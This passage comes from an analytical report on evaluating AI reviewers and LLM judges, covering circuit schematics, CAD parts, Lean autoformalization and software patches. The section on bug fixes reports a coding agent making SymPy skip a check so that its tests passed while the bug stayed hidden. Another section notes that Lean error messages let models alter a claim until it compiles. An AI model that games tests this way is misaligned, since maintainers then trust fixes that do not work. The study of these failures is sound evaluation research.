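Customers presumably find some of the comments useful. AllSpice's *How hardware engineering teams evaluate DRCY* (2026) quotes an engineering lead in defence electronics who credits DRCY with catching problems that trained reviewers had missed. In *Under the hood*, AllSpice warns that some findings will be wrong and advises engineers to try the system on their own boards and count how many findings are useful and how many are noise. One of AllSpice's sample reviews, *E2E @ 8c499679* (2026), covers 374 components on 25 pages and lists 12 potential issues in 14 components. An engineer can work through 12 comments quickly,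 but the count doesn't show how many are right or how many flaws remain in the other 360 components.

A proper test would use boards with known faults. AllSpice's conference demonstration is a start, since it uses a real design with planted connection errors. Testers could plant faults that pass ERC, such as swapped pins or a wrong resistor value, and run DRCY on both the original and the altered boards. DRCY should get credit only for naming the right pin and the right reason. Engineers would then assess all its other comments to measure precision and false alarms per board. Repeating the test with a single review per group would measure what the consensus step adds. The faults that forced hardware companies' past respins would also be realistic test cases.

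### Other tests of schematic review

Another vendor, the circuit-board company Diode, has come closer to publishing such a test. It tried its AI reviewer on a cable tester with bugs planted in the schematic, layout and firmware, which the driver-assistance company comma.ai uses as a challenge for job applicants. In a blog post, Diode engineer Ur Rehman reports that the reviewer found 22 bugs and won the $1,000 prize. The reviewer's summary lists 24 problems, 18 of them critical. But the post gives neither the number of planted bugs nor the number of false reports, so readers can't calculate a detection rate or precision. The challenge also seems to have been public for years, so the model may have seen answers to it in training.

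Diode first converted the board into its own code language for describing circuits, because it believes models reason better about structured text than about drawings. *PCB-QA* (Srinivasan and Turnbull, 2026) provides evidence for this. Its 480 yes-or-no questions cover connections, datasheets and simulated voltages on eight open-source boards. Tested on a quarter of the questions, GPT-5.4 Nano answered 43% correctly from a PDF of the schematic, 55% from the design editor's own files and 88% from a simplified text format. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 93% on the full set with the simplified format. Datasheet questions were the hardest.

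Part of the gain came from simulation results that the simplified format included and the PDF lacked. The published scores imply that about two thirds of the correct answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" would have scored higher than the 43% the model got with the PDF. These questions only test whether a model can read a design, which it has to do before it can find flaws.

Drawings may be even harder for models to judge than to read. In *MultModLM* (Kulkarni and Pudukotai Dinkarrao, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash drew diagrams of 99 digital-logic modules and rated each other's drawings on eight true-or-false criteria. The diagrams show logic inside a chip, not circuit boards. Agreement with human ratings was at or near chance level, with a kappa of 0.013 for GPT and 0.000 for Gemini. These scores are weaker evidence against the models if the humans failed the drawings on nearly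 every criterion, because kappa is always zero when one rater gives the same rating every time. In the published example, the human marked all eight criteria as failed.

Qiao and Dick tested datasheet checking at an earlier stage, when an engineer has chosen the components but not yet drawn the schematic. They used seven designs with 34 datasheets, 1,210 pages in total, and counted a check as correct only if the model used the right values and the right procedure and reached the right conclusion. In all three versions of the test, the model wrote scripts to do the arithmetic:

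- Given the datasheets and a description of the connections, it got 14.9% of the checks right.
- With written criteria for each kind of connection as well, it got 62.7% right.
- With the criteria and only the relevant datasheet values, one group of connections at a time, it got 97.5% right.

One of the criteria covers an output that sends a signal to an input. The lowest voltage the output may produce for a "high" signal must be at least the lowest voltage that the input accepts as "high":

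*V*(output high, min) ≥ *V*(input high, min)

The output's highest voltage also must not exceed the input's maximum. When given the full datasheets, the model sometimes applied the right rule to the wrong numbers. In one case, it took a current limit from one type of pin and voltage levels from another. The third version also avoids copying errors, because the model selects values by identifier and a program fetches the stored numbers.

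The 14.9% score is harsh because the model had to guess which checks were on the researchers' list, and any check it omitted counted as an error. The researchers wrote both the criteria and the answer key, which helps the other two versions. More importantly, accuracy over all checks combines the results for compatible and incompatible connections, so even the 97.5% is not a detection rate. Still, the result suggests that choosing the evidence carefully can matter more than giving the model everything.

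### Measurements and pictures of mechanical parts

Software can supply much of the evidence about a mechanical part by measuring it. *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a system that turns a written request into a program that builds a three-dimensional part. One model plans the part and another writes the program. If the program crashes, a model repairs it, up to three times. Once the program runs, a judge decides whether the part matches the request. If it doesn't, another model revises the program, up to five times.

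The judge, Claude Opus, receives the request, the program, three rendered views of the part, and exact measurements from the geometry software, including volume, overall dimensions and number of faces. A deterministic check also fails any part that isn't a valid, watertight solid, regardless of the judge's verdict.

Barkley and colleagues wrote 100 requests, each with a correct reference part, and compared the full system with two reduced versions. In the table, distance is the average squared distance between the surfaces of the generated and reference parts, in square millimetres. Overlap is the volume the two parts share divided by the volume they cover together.

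| Version | Programs that ran | Median distance | Mean distance | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call to the generating model | 95% | 0.55 | 28.37 | 0.81 |
| Full system, no images for the judge | 99% | 0.48 | 18.19 | 0.96 |
| Full system | 100% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

The images made no difference to the median distance but sharply reduced the mean, because a few parts were no longer badly wrong. On the 25 most complex parts, the mean distance was 49.68 without images and 1.42 with them. Barkley and colleagues write that simpler parts did about as well without images. But their overall mean implies that those parts had an average distance of about 8 without images and 0.5 with them, so a few of the simple parts must have gone wrong too.

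These scores for the parts show that the whole system works better than a single call. They are weaker evidence about the judge, which accepted 88 of the 100 parts at the first attempt, so its feedback could have improved only the other 12. The comparison with a single call also includes the benefit of the planning model, the program repairs and a library of reference documentation.

The judge eventually accepted all 100 parts, including some that were wrong. Two complex parts had F1 scores of only 0.57 and 0.59 for matching the reference surface to within 1 mm. Another part, a quadcopter frame, had small gaps between the arms and the hub that made it unfit for manufacture. It passed the validity check and the judge on the first attempt, and its overlap with the reference was 0.985. The gaps were hard to see in the three views. If the gaps completely separated the arms from the hub, a program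 could have caught the flaw by counting the pieces.

Barkley and colleagues could easily use the reference parts to test the judge directly. They could move a hole or thin a wall in some parts, leave others unchanged, and count how often the judge rejects each group.

### Adding a vision model to geometric scores

de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà (2026), in *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation*, compared two kinds of feedback in a system called LLMForge. Seven language models received 97 requests for plates, boxes, cylinders and L-shaped brackets. They filled in a form with the dimensions and hole positions, a program built the part, and the model could revise the form up to three times. In one version, all the feedback came from rules and geometric measurements, such as whether the holes were visible from above. The other version added a critic, the vision model Qwen2.5-VL-72B,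 which looked at three views and listed missing or incorrect features.

With the critic, the four best models' overall scores fell from about 0.89 to 0.85. De Curtò and colleagues attribute this to a more demanding assessment, but they also changed the formula. The critic's mark made up a fifth of the new score and averaged only 0.51 to 0.63 for these models, so the parts may have been just as good as before.

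Revision also seemed to stay useful for longer with the critic. The four models usually produced their best version at the first revision when they had geometric feedback alone, but with the critic, two of them most often did so at the second. However, "best" means the highest overall score, which includes the mark given by the critic whose advice the models were following.

The geometric scores are also flawed. Cylinders scored 0.04 to 0.07 lower than plates and brackets, which de Curtò and colleagues attribute to the cylinders' lack of holes and the critic's caution. The formula is probably also a cause, because the score is partly based on how much of its bounding rectangle a part fills when seen from above. An upright cylinder appears as a circle, which fills only 79% of a square, so even a perfect cylinder loses 0.02 to 0.03 points overall.

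INTELLECT-3 had the worst overall score and produced a usable shape for only 29% of the requests, yet the critic gave it high marks. De Curtò and colleagues suggest that its parts looked plausible to the critic despite failing the geometric checks. But a part with no shape cannot be rendered, so the critic's average may cover only the minority that succeeded.

Across all seven models, the critic's marks correlated at 0.78 with the overall score, and the geometric visual score correlated at 0.96. De Curtò and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the critic detects flaws the geometric score misses. Random marking would also lower the correlation, and the study compares the critic only with other automatic scores. To tell these explanations apart, an engineer would have to check a sample of the flaws the critic reported against the parts themselves.

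## Mathematical statements that compile but say the wrong thing

Geometry software can measure a bracket, but it can't tell whether the bracket is the one somebody asked for. Mathematics has the same problem, even though its rule-based checkers are unusually powerful. Lean is a widely used proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. A mathematician writes a claim and its proof in Lean's formal language. Lean checks that the claim is well formed (for example, that it doesn't add a number to a set) and that the proof proves the claim.

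This Lean statement expresses the rule that (−1)*a* = −*a* in any ring, a system with addition and multiplication such as the integers:

`theorem sign_rule {R : Type*} [Ring R] (a : R) : (-1) * a = -a := by sorry`

The brackets introduce a ring `R` and one of its elements, `a`. The claim comes next, and `sorry` stands in for the missing proof. The definition of a ring comes from Mathlib, a large library that Lean's users maintain.

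Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* that Lean accepts any valid proof of the stated proposition. It doesn't check whether that proposition is the one its writer meant, so a valid proof of the wrong statement also passes. This matters most when a language model translates ordinary mathematics into Lean, a task called autoformalization, because the model then writes the statement. Researchers call a translation faithful if it makes the same claim as the original.

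*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes an algebra exercise that asks students to show that a matrix group contains the identity matrix. The exercise defines the group as a nonempty set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses. A model translated these conditions into Lean almost word for word. But Mathlib assigns an inverse to every matrix, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version, yet it does not contain the identity. The translation compiled, but it omitted the textbook's unstated assumption that the matrices are invertible, and so turned a true statement into a false one.

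### 227 textbook statements and two judges

To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues collected 227 statements from four university textbooks: 97 in algebra, 63 in topology, 48 in real analysis and 19 in complex analysis. The books contain no Lean code, and one statement can have several faithful translations, so there was no answer key to compare with.

The study used two LLM judges from different model families, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each compared the original statement with its Lean translation and graded the translation from 0 to 10. The rubric reserves 9 and 10 for translations with at most a tiny mismatch, and gives 4 to 6 to those that compile but lack a key hypothesis or use the wrong domain. The study accepted a translation only if it compiled and both judges gave it at least 9.

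All eight systems in the main comparison produced some translations that compiled but failed this test. The share that compiled exceeded the share accepted by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The gap was largest for the researchers' own agent, which ran GPT-5.2 with tools for drafting, searching Mathlib and reading Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 198 of the 227 statements (87.2%), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%).

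The error messages explain much of that gap. In a single attempt without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. Given only Lean's error messages, it produced 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. The messages help a model produce valid Lean, which it can do by changing the claim. In one repaired statement about loops in the complex plane, the condition no longer mentioned the loop it was supposed to restrict, so it was always true.

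Longer repairs succeeded less often. Among agents that could read the error messages, 83% of runs with one or two steps ended in an accepted translation, compared with 11% of runs with 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements probably need more steps, so difficulty may explain both the longer runs and the lower acceptance rate.

### How the judges compared with human reviewers

These results depend on the judges, so Zhang and colleagues had people check the judges' grades. In the most independent test, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated 60 randomly chosen statements. One output was missing, and three reviewers scored the other 59 without seeing the judges' grades. Their majority verdict matched the judges' in 54 cases (91.5%). The reviewers confirmed 44 of the judges' 46 acceptances (95.7%) and 10 of their 13 rejections (76.9%).

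The last figure overstates how well the judges did. Six of the 13 rejected outputs did not compile, and the audit's rules counted those as unfaithful regardless of what the reviewers thought of the mathematics. Of the seven that compiled, the reviewers confirmed four as unfaithful.

Two other audits covered the researchers' own agent. An expert confirmed 67 of 70 accepted translations, again 95.7%. Three reviewers then examined all 67 that had compiled but failed, and confirmed 54 of the rejections (80.6%). Extending the expert's result to all 131 acceptances gives this estimate for the agent:

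| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judges | about 125 | about 6 |
| Rejected by the judges | 13 | 54 |

The judges were stricter than the reviewers, accepting 131 of the agent's translations where the reviewers would have accepted about 138. The rule favors rejection, because a low grade from either judge is enough to reject a translation. Wrongful rejections were about twice as common as wrongful acceptances because there were more faithful translations than unfaithful ones. The judges made both errors at about the same rate, rejecting roughly 9% of the faithful translations and accepting roughly 9% of the unfaithful ones.

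On Aristotle's output, the judges and reviewers were almost equally strict, accepting 46 and 47 translations respectively. The difference in strictness also depends on how one combines the reviewers' opinions. If a translation had needed at least a 9 from every reviewer who scored it, only 34 of the 46 that the judges accepted would have passed, and the judges would look lenient.

The reviewers often disagreed. Pairs of them gave the same verdict on 76% to 91% of Aristotle's outputs. On 69 rejected translations from the two systems, pairs agreed on only 70% to 75%, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.12 and 0.27, not far above chance. One reviewer considered 22 of the agent's 67 rejected translations faithful, while another accepted only eight of the 62 they scored. The three reviewers scored the matrix-group translation 10, 5 and 2. Two of them also co-wrote the study.

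Some disagreements are about standards. Aristotle translated a claim that a certain map is an "injective homomorphism" (a structure-preserving map that never sends two elements to the same place) by stating only that the map is injective. In Mathlib, the map's type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Two reviewers rejected the translation, one accepted it, and both judges gave it 10.

Others are plain mistakes. Later checks in Lean showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One of them omitted the condition *a* ≤ *b*, without which the statement is false.

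### High agreement with most errors missed

A judge can also reach about 90% agreement and still miss most errors. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) tested a system that revises translations using several narrow checks. Lean performs some of the checks, and GPT-5.4-mini judges the others. Each of the judge's checks answers a single question, such as whether each formal statement matches its source sentence or whether every claim in the source appears in the translation.

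Annotators labelled first drafts for 25 problems from each of four datasets without seeing the judges' verdicts. These are the results for the statement judge on the two Lean datasets:

| | ProofNet (undergraduate exercises) | miniF2F (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotators | 90.5% | 94.0% |
| Faithful statements rejected | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| Unfaithful statements missed | 73.3% | 9.8% |

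The figures in the ProofNet column are consistent with each other because most of the statements were faithful. If *e* is the share that were unfaithful, the overall disagreement rate is 0.733*e* + 0.006(1 − *e*) = 0.095, so *e* is about 12%. A judge that passed every statement would therefore have agreed with the annotators about 88% of the time, only two or three points less than the real judge.

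The 73.3% is a rough figure because only 13 of the ProofNet drafts contained a statement error. Xu and colleagues also chose many problems on which two judges disagreed, then weighted the results to correct for this. Without the weights, the judge caught 54% of the errors. Even so, the difference between the two datasets is large enough that a good result on competition problems is poor evidence that a judge will do well on university exercises.

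The study's own results probably overstate how many translations are faithful. A different judge, which the researchers used only for evaluation, rated 75.6% of the system's final ProofNet translations as faithful, but it missed 72% of the translations that annotators had labeled unfaithful.

Zhang and colleagues' judges did better on translations by the team's own agent, catching about nine in ten of the unfaithful ones. Among Aristotle's translations, the reviewers found only six that compiled but were unfaithful, and the judges caught four of them. Six cases are too few to establish a detection rate, regardless of the overall agreement.

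### When the generator overtakes the judge

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two models newer than their judges. Each had a single attempt per statement and no tools. Their output compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, more than the agent's had. GPT-5.2 was the only judge this time, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was unavailable. It accepted 83.3% of the statements from each model, whereas it had accepted 20.7% of its own from a single attempt.

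That left 54 translations that compiled but were rejected, 25 from Astra and 29 from Opus. To find out why, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 agents, which could test definitions in Lean, attribute each rejection to a translation error, a judge error or a defective textbook statement. GPT-6.1 Sol then checked the agents' work and decided the cases where only one of the two models identified a translation error.

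The review attributed only four of the 54 rejections to translation errors, 32 to the judge, 11 to defective statements, and seven to both the judge and a defective statement. The same kind of review found translation errors in 132 of 145 rejections for the seven older systems that had also translated in a single attempt.

Several of GPT-5.2's objections were mathematically wrong. It marked down a statement about permutations after wrongly identifying a product as the inverse of the intended cycle. Computing the product in Lean gave the intended cycle. In other cases it rejected unusual but equivalent formulations. It also handled textbook errors inconsistently. One exercise requires the wrong one of two spaces to be Hausdorff (a condition that separates points). Opus and Astra both copied the error and wrote essentially the same statement, but GPT-5.2 gave Opus 10 and Astra 4.

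Opus reviewed some of its own translations and may have favoured them. In tests against human labels, the review had also missed about one translation error in six. Correcting for that would raise the four errors to about five, if the review catches the newer models' mistakes as often as the older models'.

Lean provides some evidence independent of either reviewer. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 rejected one model's translation and accepted an essentially identical one from the other model. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine of them. One pair was identical character for character but received grades of 10 and 2.

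GPT-5.2 graded each translation five more times and still rejected 37 of the 50 that the review had cleared of translation errors, so most of these rejections were not random slips. Supplying the relevant Mathlib definitions made almost no difference. Counting a rejection only when Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected the translation removed 20 of the wrongful rejections and kept all four real errors, but only 12% of the remaining rejections were real errors.

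### Why a fixed judge looks worse as generators improve

GPT-5.2 need not have become a worse judge for this to happen. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a share *f* of faithful translations and wrongly accepts a share *m* of unfaithful ones. If a share *e* of the compiling translations is unfaithful, the proportion of rejections that are real errors is

*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

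This is the precision calculation from the start of the report, now with the judge held fixed while the generator improves. With *f* and *m* both at 10%, close to the estimates for the agent, 1,000 compiling translations give these results:

| Unfaithful share | Unfaithful, rejected | Faithful, rejected | Rejections that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
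| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0% |

As the generator improves, the judge rejects fewer real errors, but wrongful rejections increase slightly because more of the translations are faithful. Wrongful rejections become the majority once *e* falls below *f*/(1 − *m* + *f*), which is 10% here and generally about the judge's false-alarm rate.

The judge's mistakes also hide much of a generator's improvement. When a generator cuts its error rate from 5% to 1%, rejections fall only from 140 to 108. The judge would reject one translation in ten even if the generator were perfect.

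The judge can still rank generators correctly as long as Youden's J, here 1 − *f* − *m*, is above zero, because its errors then shrink the gaps between generators without reversing them. This holds only if the judge's error rates are the same for every generator, and a newer one may write in a style that the judge handles differently. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected about 8% of the agent's faithful translations. The corresponding figures were at least 11% for Astra and at least 12% for Opus, or about 8% for each without the rejections that involved defective statements.

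Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from Astra and Opus, so the two models' error rates are unknown. The textbooks are public, and both models may have seen the statements in training. The review supports the narrower conclusion that the 11- and 13-point gaps between the share of translations that compiled and the share the judge accepted are very weak evidence of how often these models mistranslate.

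### Two judges with the same blind spots

Requiring two judges to agree before accepting a translation catches more unfaithful translations only if the judges make different errors. Suppose each accepts 10% of unfaithful translations. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%, but if they always make the same errors, both will accept 10%.

Zhang and colleagues' two judges were much closer to the second case. Across all the systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Two excellent judges would also agree nearly all the time, so the human audits are better evidence on whether these two share errors. In the expert's sample, GPT-5.2 had accepted three unfaithful translations from the agent, and Gemini had accepted all three. Among all the agent's translations, Gemini rejected only three that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and the reviewers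 considered two of those faithful.

The same pattern appeared in an earlier version of this work, *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026), which used 400 statements. Of the full agent's translations, GPT-5.2 accepted 248, and Gemini accepted 242 of those. *FormalScience* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini with a much smaller Qwen model as judges of Lean translations. For the two best generators, more than 95% of the judges' disagreements were cases where GPT accepted a translation and Qwen rejected it. When one judge is simply more lenient than the other, its approval adds little to the stricter judge's.

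Adding a judge that asks a different question does not necessarily catch the missed errors either. Xu and colleagues' judge for missing claims also missed 92% of the unfaithful outputs that their statement judge missed. Both judges ran on the same model.

Larger studies outside mathematics have measured how often judges make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means two judges always fail on the same items.

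A standard formula converts such a correlation, *r*, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

where *k* is the actual number. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 3/2.12, or about 1.4. This figure describes how much evidence the votes contain and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the judges was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Kohli scored them against the majority of 100 human annotators and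 deliberately included sentences that divide people, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help in Hossain and colleagues' tests. The leading models' errors were about as strongly correlated across companies as within one. The errors of leading models and weaker open models had a correlation of only 0.07, so a panel mixing the two gave more independent judgments. But the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, because the weaker judges were wrong more often.

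Judges can agree with each other because they share preferences that experts don't have. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two judges of literature reviews agreed on more than 70% of comparisons, including on qualities where they matched experts poorly.

### What an equivalence proof can settle

If a trusted Lean version of a statement exists, a program can compare a new translation with it without using an LLM judge. One method, called BEq, tries to prove each statement from the other and declares them equivalent if it finds both proofs. *ITPEval* (2026) points out that equivalent statements can fail this test, because a proof may need steps that the search doesn't allow.

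Zhang and colleagues had no trusted translations to use as references, so they used 40 of the agent's translations that the expert had confirmed. They compared these with accepted translations of the same statements from seven other versions of the agent. BEq certified 113 of the 183 pairs (61.7%) as equivalent, including 67 in which the two translations were written differently. This is good evidence that the translations in those pairs were correctly accepted. The other 70 pairs remain undecided.

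Logical equivalence is too weak a test of whether a formal statement is a correct translation. Any two theorems imply each other, because each can be proved without the other. By that standard, 2 + 2 = 4 would be an acceptable translation of Pythagoras' theorem. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) therefore argues for comparing the corresponding parts of two statements instead of only their overall truth.

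BEq limits the steps in the proof and requires it to use the assumed statement. *SemantEq* (2026) shows that this can fail, with pairs of statements that pass BEq or a later version of it even though people labeled them as different. The strictest alternative accepts only statements that Lean can match by unfolding definitions. It treats 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 as the same but rejects *y* + *x* = *z* as a version of *x* + *y* = *z*.

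The trusted version may also be wrong. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ProofNet exercise about vector spaces whose official Lean version covered only complex numbers, although the textbook's author had explained earlier that such statements apply to both real and complex numbers. Until experts corrected the official version, even a perfect equivalence check would have accepted translations with the same mistake and rejected a faithful one.

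The exercise doesn't specify which numbers it covers, so neither a person nor a model could settle the question from that sentence alone. Feng and colleagues tested whether models notice when such information is missing. They removed the surrounding text from 146 pairs of informal and Lean statements, which left 85 impossible to decide. The best of eight models recognised only 28% of those 85 as undecidable, and often gave a definite verdict on the rest. On a larger set of 460 pairs with the context included, GPT-6 Astra was the best at locating defects, but it found every defect in only 34% of the faulty translations.

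## Bug fixes that pass their tests

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do, so engineers rely on tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A bug fix is usually a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. The strictest automatic check in most projects is that the test that exposed the bug now passes and no other test fails, but a patch can meet both conditions and still be a bad fix.

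A faulty bug fix can pass its tests by hiding the symptom. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation off, creating a point at (1, 2) produced an error about imaginary coordinates, because SymPy's check for imaginary numbers always came out true in that mode. The developers corrected the check. A coding agent called CodeStory made SymPy skip it whenever evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but in that mode SymPy would now accept a point that did have an imaginary coordinate.

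A patch can also pass its tests but break something they don't cover. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects, runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed each issue. Wang and colleagues took passing patches from three agents and ran each project's other tests as well, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write new tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, which revealed differences in behavior for 29.6% of the passing patches. Not every difference is an error, but the researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that the tests the benchmark skipped and the gaps in the tests it ran together inflated the agents' success rates by about six percentage points.

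Some patches produce the right output but ignore a design requirement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition in which models were asked to write one function for printing all of a program's warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error stream. The output is the same for now, but if someone later changes where the function sends its text, the lines of a single warning will end up in different places. A test that compares output can't detect this flaw, which the benchmark treats as a reason to refuse the patch.

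*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) uses an LLM judge with a voting mechanism to check requirements of this kind. The judge can also answer "neutral" when a requirement doesn't apply to a patch, such as a rule about using an interface that the patch never touches.

### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models and say whether they would merge them. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged.

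METR did not tell the maintainers where each patch came from. This matters because the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones, even when both had passed automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher.

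The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides each model's success rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

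Dividing by 0.68 treats every rejected human patch as a reviewer's mistake, but some may have deserved rejection by current standards. The division also does not account for careless reviewers accepting patches they should reject. METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current agents may do better.

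The maintainers' reasons included poor style, breaking other code and failing to fix the issue despite passing the tests. METR found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, including style. Rule-based tools may not detect such gains. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) ran two code-quality checkers on patches for 71 issues that both Claude Sonnet 4 and the later Claude Opus 4.6 had fixed, and found no significant difference between the two models. Either the newer patches were no cleaner, or the checkers' rules don't cover what maintainers care about.

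### Getting people to agree on a valid fix

Human opinion is an unreliable standard for testing a judge if maintainers reject a third of the patches that their own projects merged. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a study at Google, measured how unreliable it is. The study used bugs found by sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for faults such as reading uninitialised memory.

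Three of the researchers, all developers, each wrote their own criteria for five bugs and then judged 52 patches that had passed the tests. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.31. They disagreed about the root cause of the bugs, whether to tolerate unnecessary changes, and requirements unrelated to the output, such as performance. Sometimes they had misunderstood the code.

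Much of the disagreement came from the criteria. When the raters judged the patches again using a colleague's criteria, their new verdicts agreed only moderately with their earlier ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.35 to 0.49). Two people using the same criteria reached 0.53 to 0.84. The three raters then worked out a standard template and wrote one shared rubric per bug. Three new raters who used these rubrics on the same patches reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.66.

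In one example, a C++ class had a new variable that no constructor initialised. The rubric requires a patch to:

- initialise the variable
- give it the value that means "unset"
- do this at the point where the class declares the variable
- change the class itself and not work around the problem in the test.

The third requirement is partly a matter of style. A patch that set the same value in every constructor would also fix the bug, but a rater following the rubric would have to reject it. Sharing a rubric makes raters more consistent, but if the rubric is wrong, they will make the same mistakes.

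### Drafting the rubrics and correcting them

Writing a rubric by hand for every bug takes time, so Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft them from the bug report and the developers' actual fix. One developer corrected each draft and another checked the corrections. Of 50 drafts, 44 needed changes, and the median edit was equal to 14% of the text.

The model's draft rubrics mostly erred by requiring too much. Reviewers deleted material from 39 rubrics and added something to only three. In 31 cases they removed requirements that a correct fix didn't need, such as keeping changes to a minimum. Ten drafts described the developers' solution so closely that other valid solutions would fail, and nine contained factual errors, including wrong explanations of the bug.

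Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as the judge. It received the bug report, a patch and the corrected rubric, and answered "valid" or "invalid". The test covered 115 patches for 48 bugs, all of which had passed the test that reproduced the bug. Three of the researchers labelled every patch independently, using the same rubrics, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They had agreed unanimously on 81 patches and disagreed on 34. The published rates imply these counts:

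| | Unanimous | Disputed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, accepted by the judge | 33 | 8 | 41 |
| Valid, rejected | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Invalid, accepted | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Invalid, rejected | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| Precision of acceptances | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Precision here is the share of accepted patches that were valid, not the share of reported flaws that were real. On the full set, about a third of the patches the judge accepted were invalid. It correctly rejected 49 of the 71 invalid patches (69%) and wrongly rejected 3 of the 44 valid ones (7%).

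Of its 52 rejections, 49 were correct, and they were much more reliable than its acceptances. That rate was high partly because 62% of all the patches it judged were invalid. If only 10% had been invalid, the same error rates would make only about half of its rejections correct.

Shi and colleagues point out that the human raters had also disagreed about 14 of the 22 patches that the judge wrongly accepted, and they take this as a sign that those patches are hard to judge. But the judge was right about only 19 of the 34 disputed patches, while rejecting all of them would have been right for 25. In 15 cases, the raters disagreed because a rater had overlooked something the rubric required, not because of a difference of opinion. The judge made similar errors, overlooking requirements in ten cases and differing from the raters about unnecessary changes in nine.

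A kappa of 0.75 therefore describes the easier patches, and nobody knows in advance which patches those are. The raters and the judge also worked from the same rubrics, so the test measures how well the judge applies a rubric and would not reveal a bad requirement in it.

### What the corrections changed

The researchers repeated the test with the uncorrected drafts, and again with the developers' fix in place of a rubric. The published rates imply these results on all 115 patches:

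| Given to the judge | Valid patches accepted (of 44) | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected rubric | 41 | 22 | 0.57 |
| Draft rubric | 29 | 19 | 0.38 |
| Developers' fix, no rubric | 37 | 29 | 0.39 |

The judge accepted 12 more valid patches with the corrected rubrics than with the draft rubrics, probably because reviewers had removed many needless requirements. It did not get better at catching invalid patches, accepting 22 with the corrected rubrics and 19 with the drafts. Shi and colleagues credit the corrections with raising precision from 0.60 to 0.65, but precision rose only because the judge accepted more valid patches. The comparison also favours the corrected rubrics, because the raters had used them to produce the labels.

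### The 219 rejections

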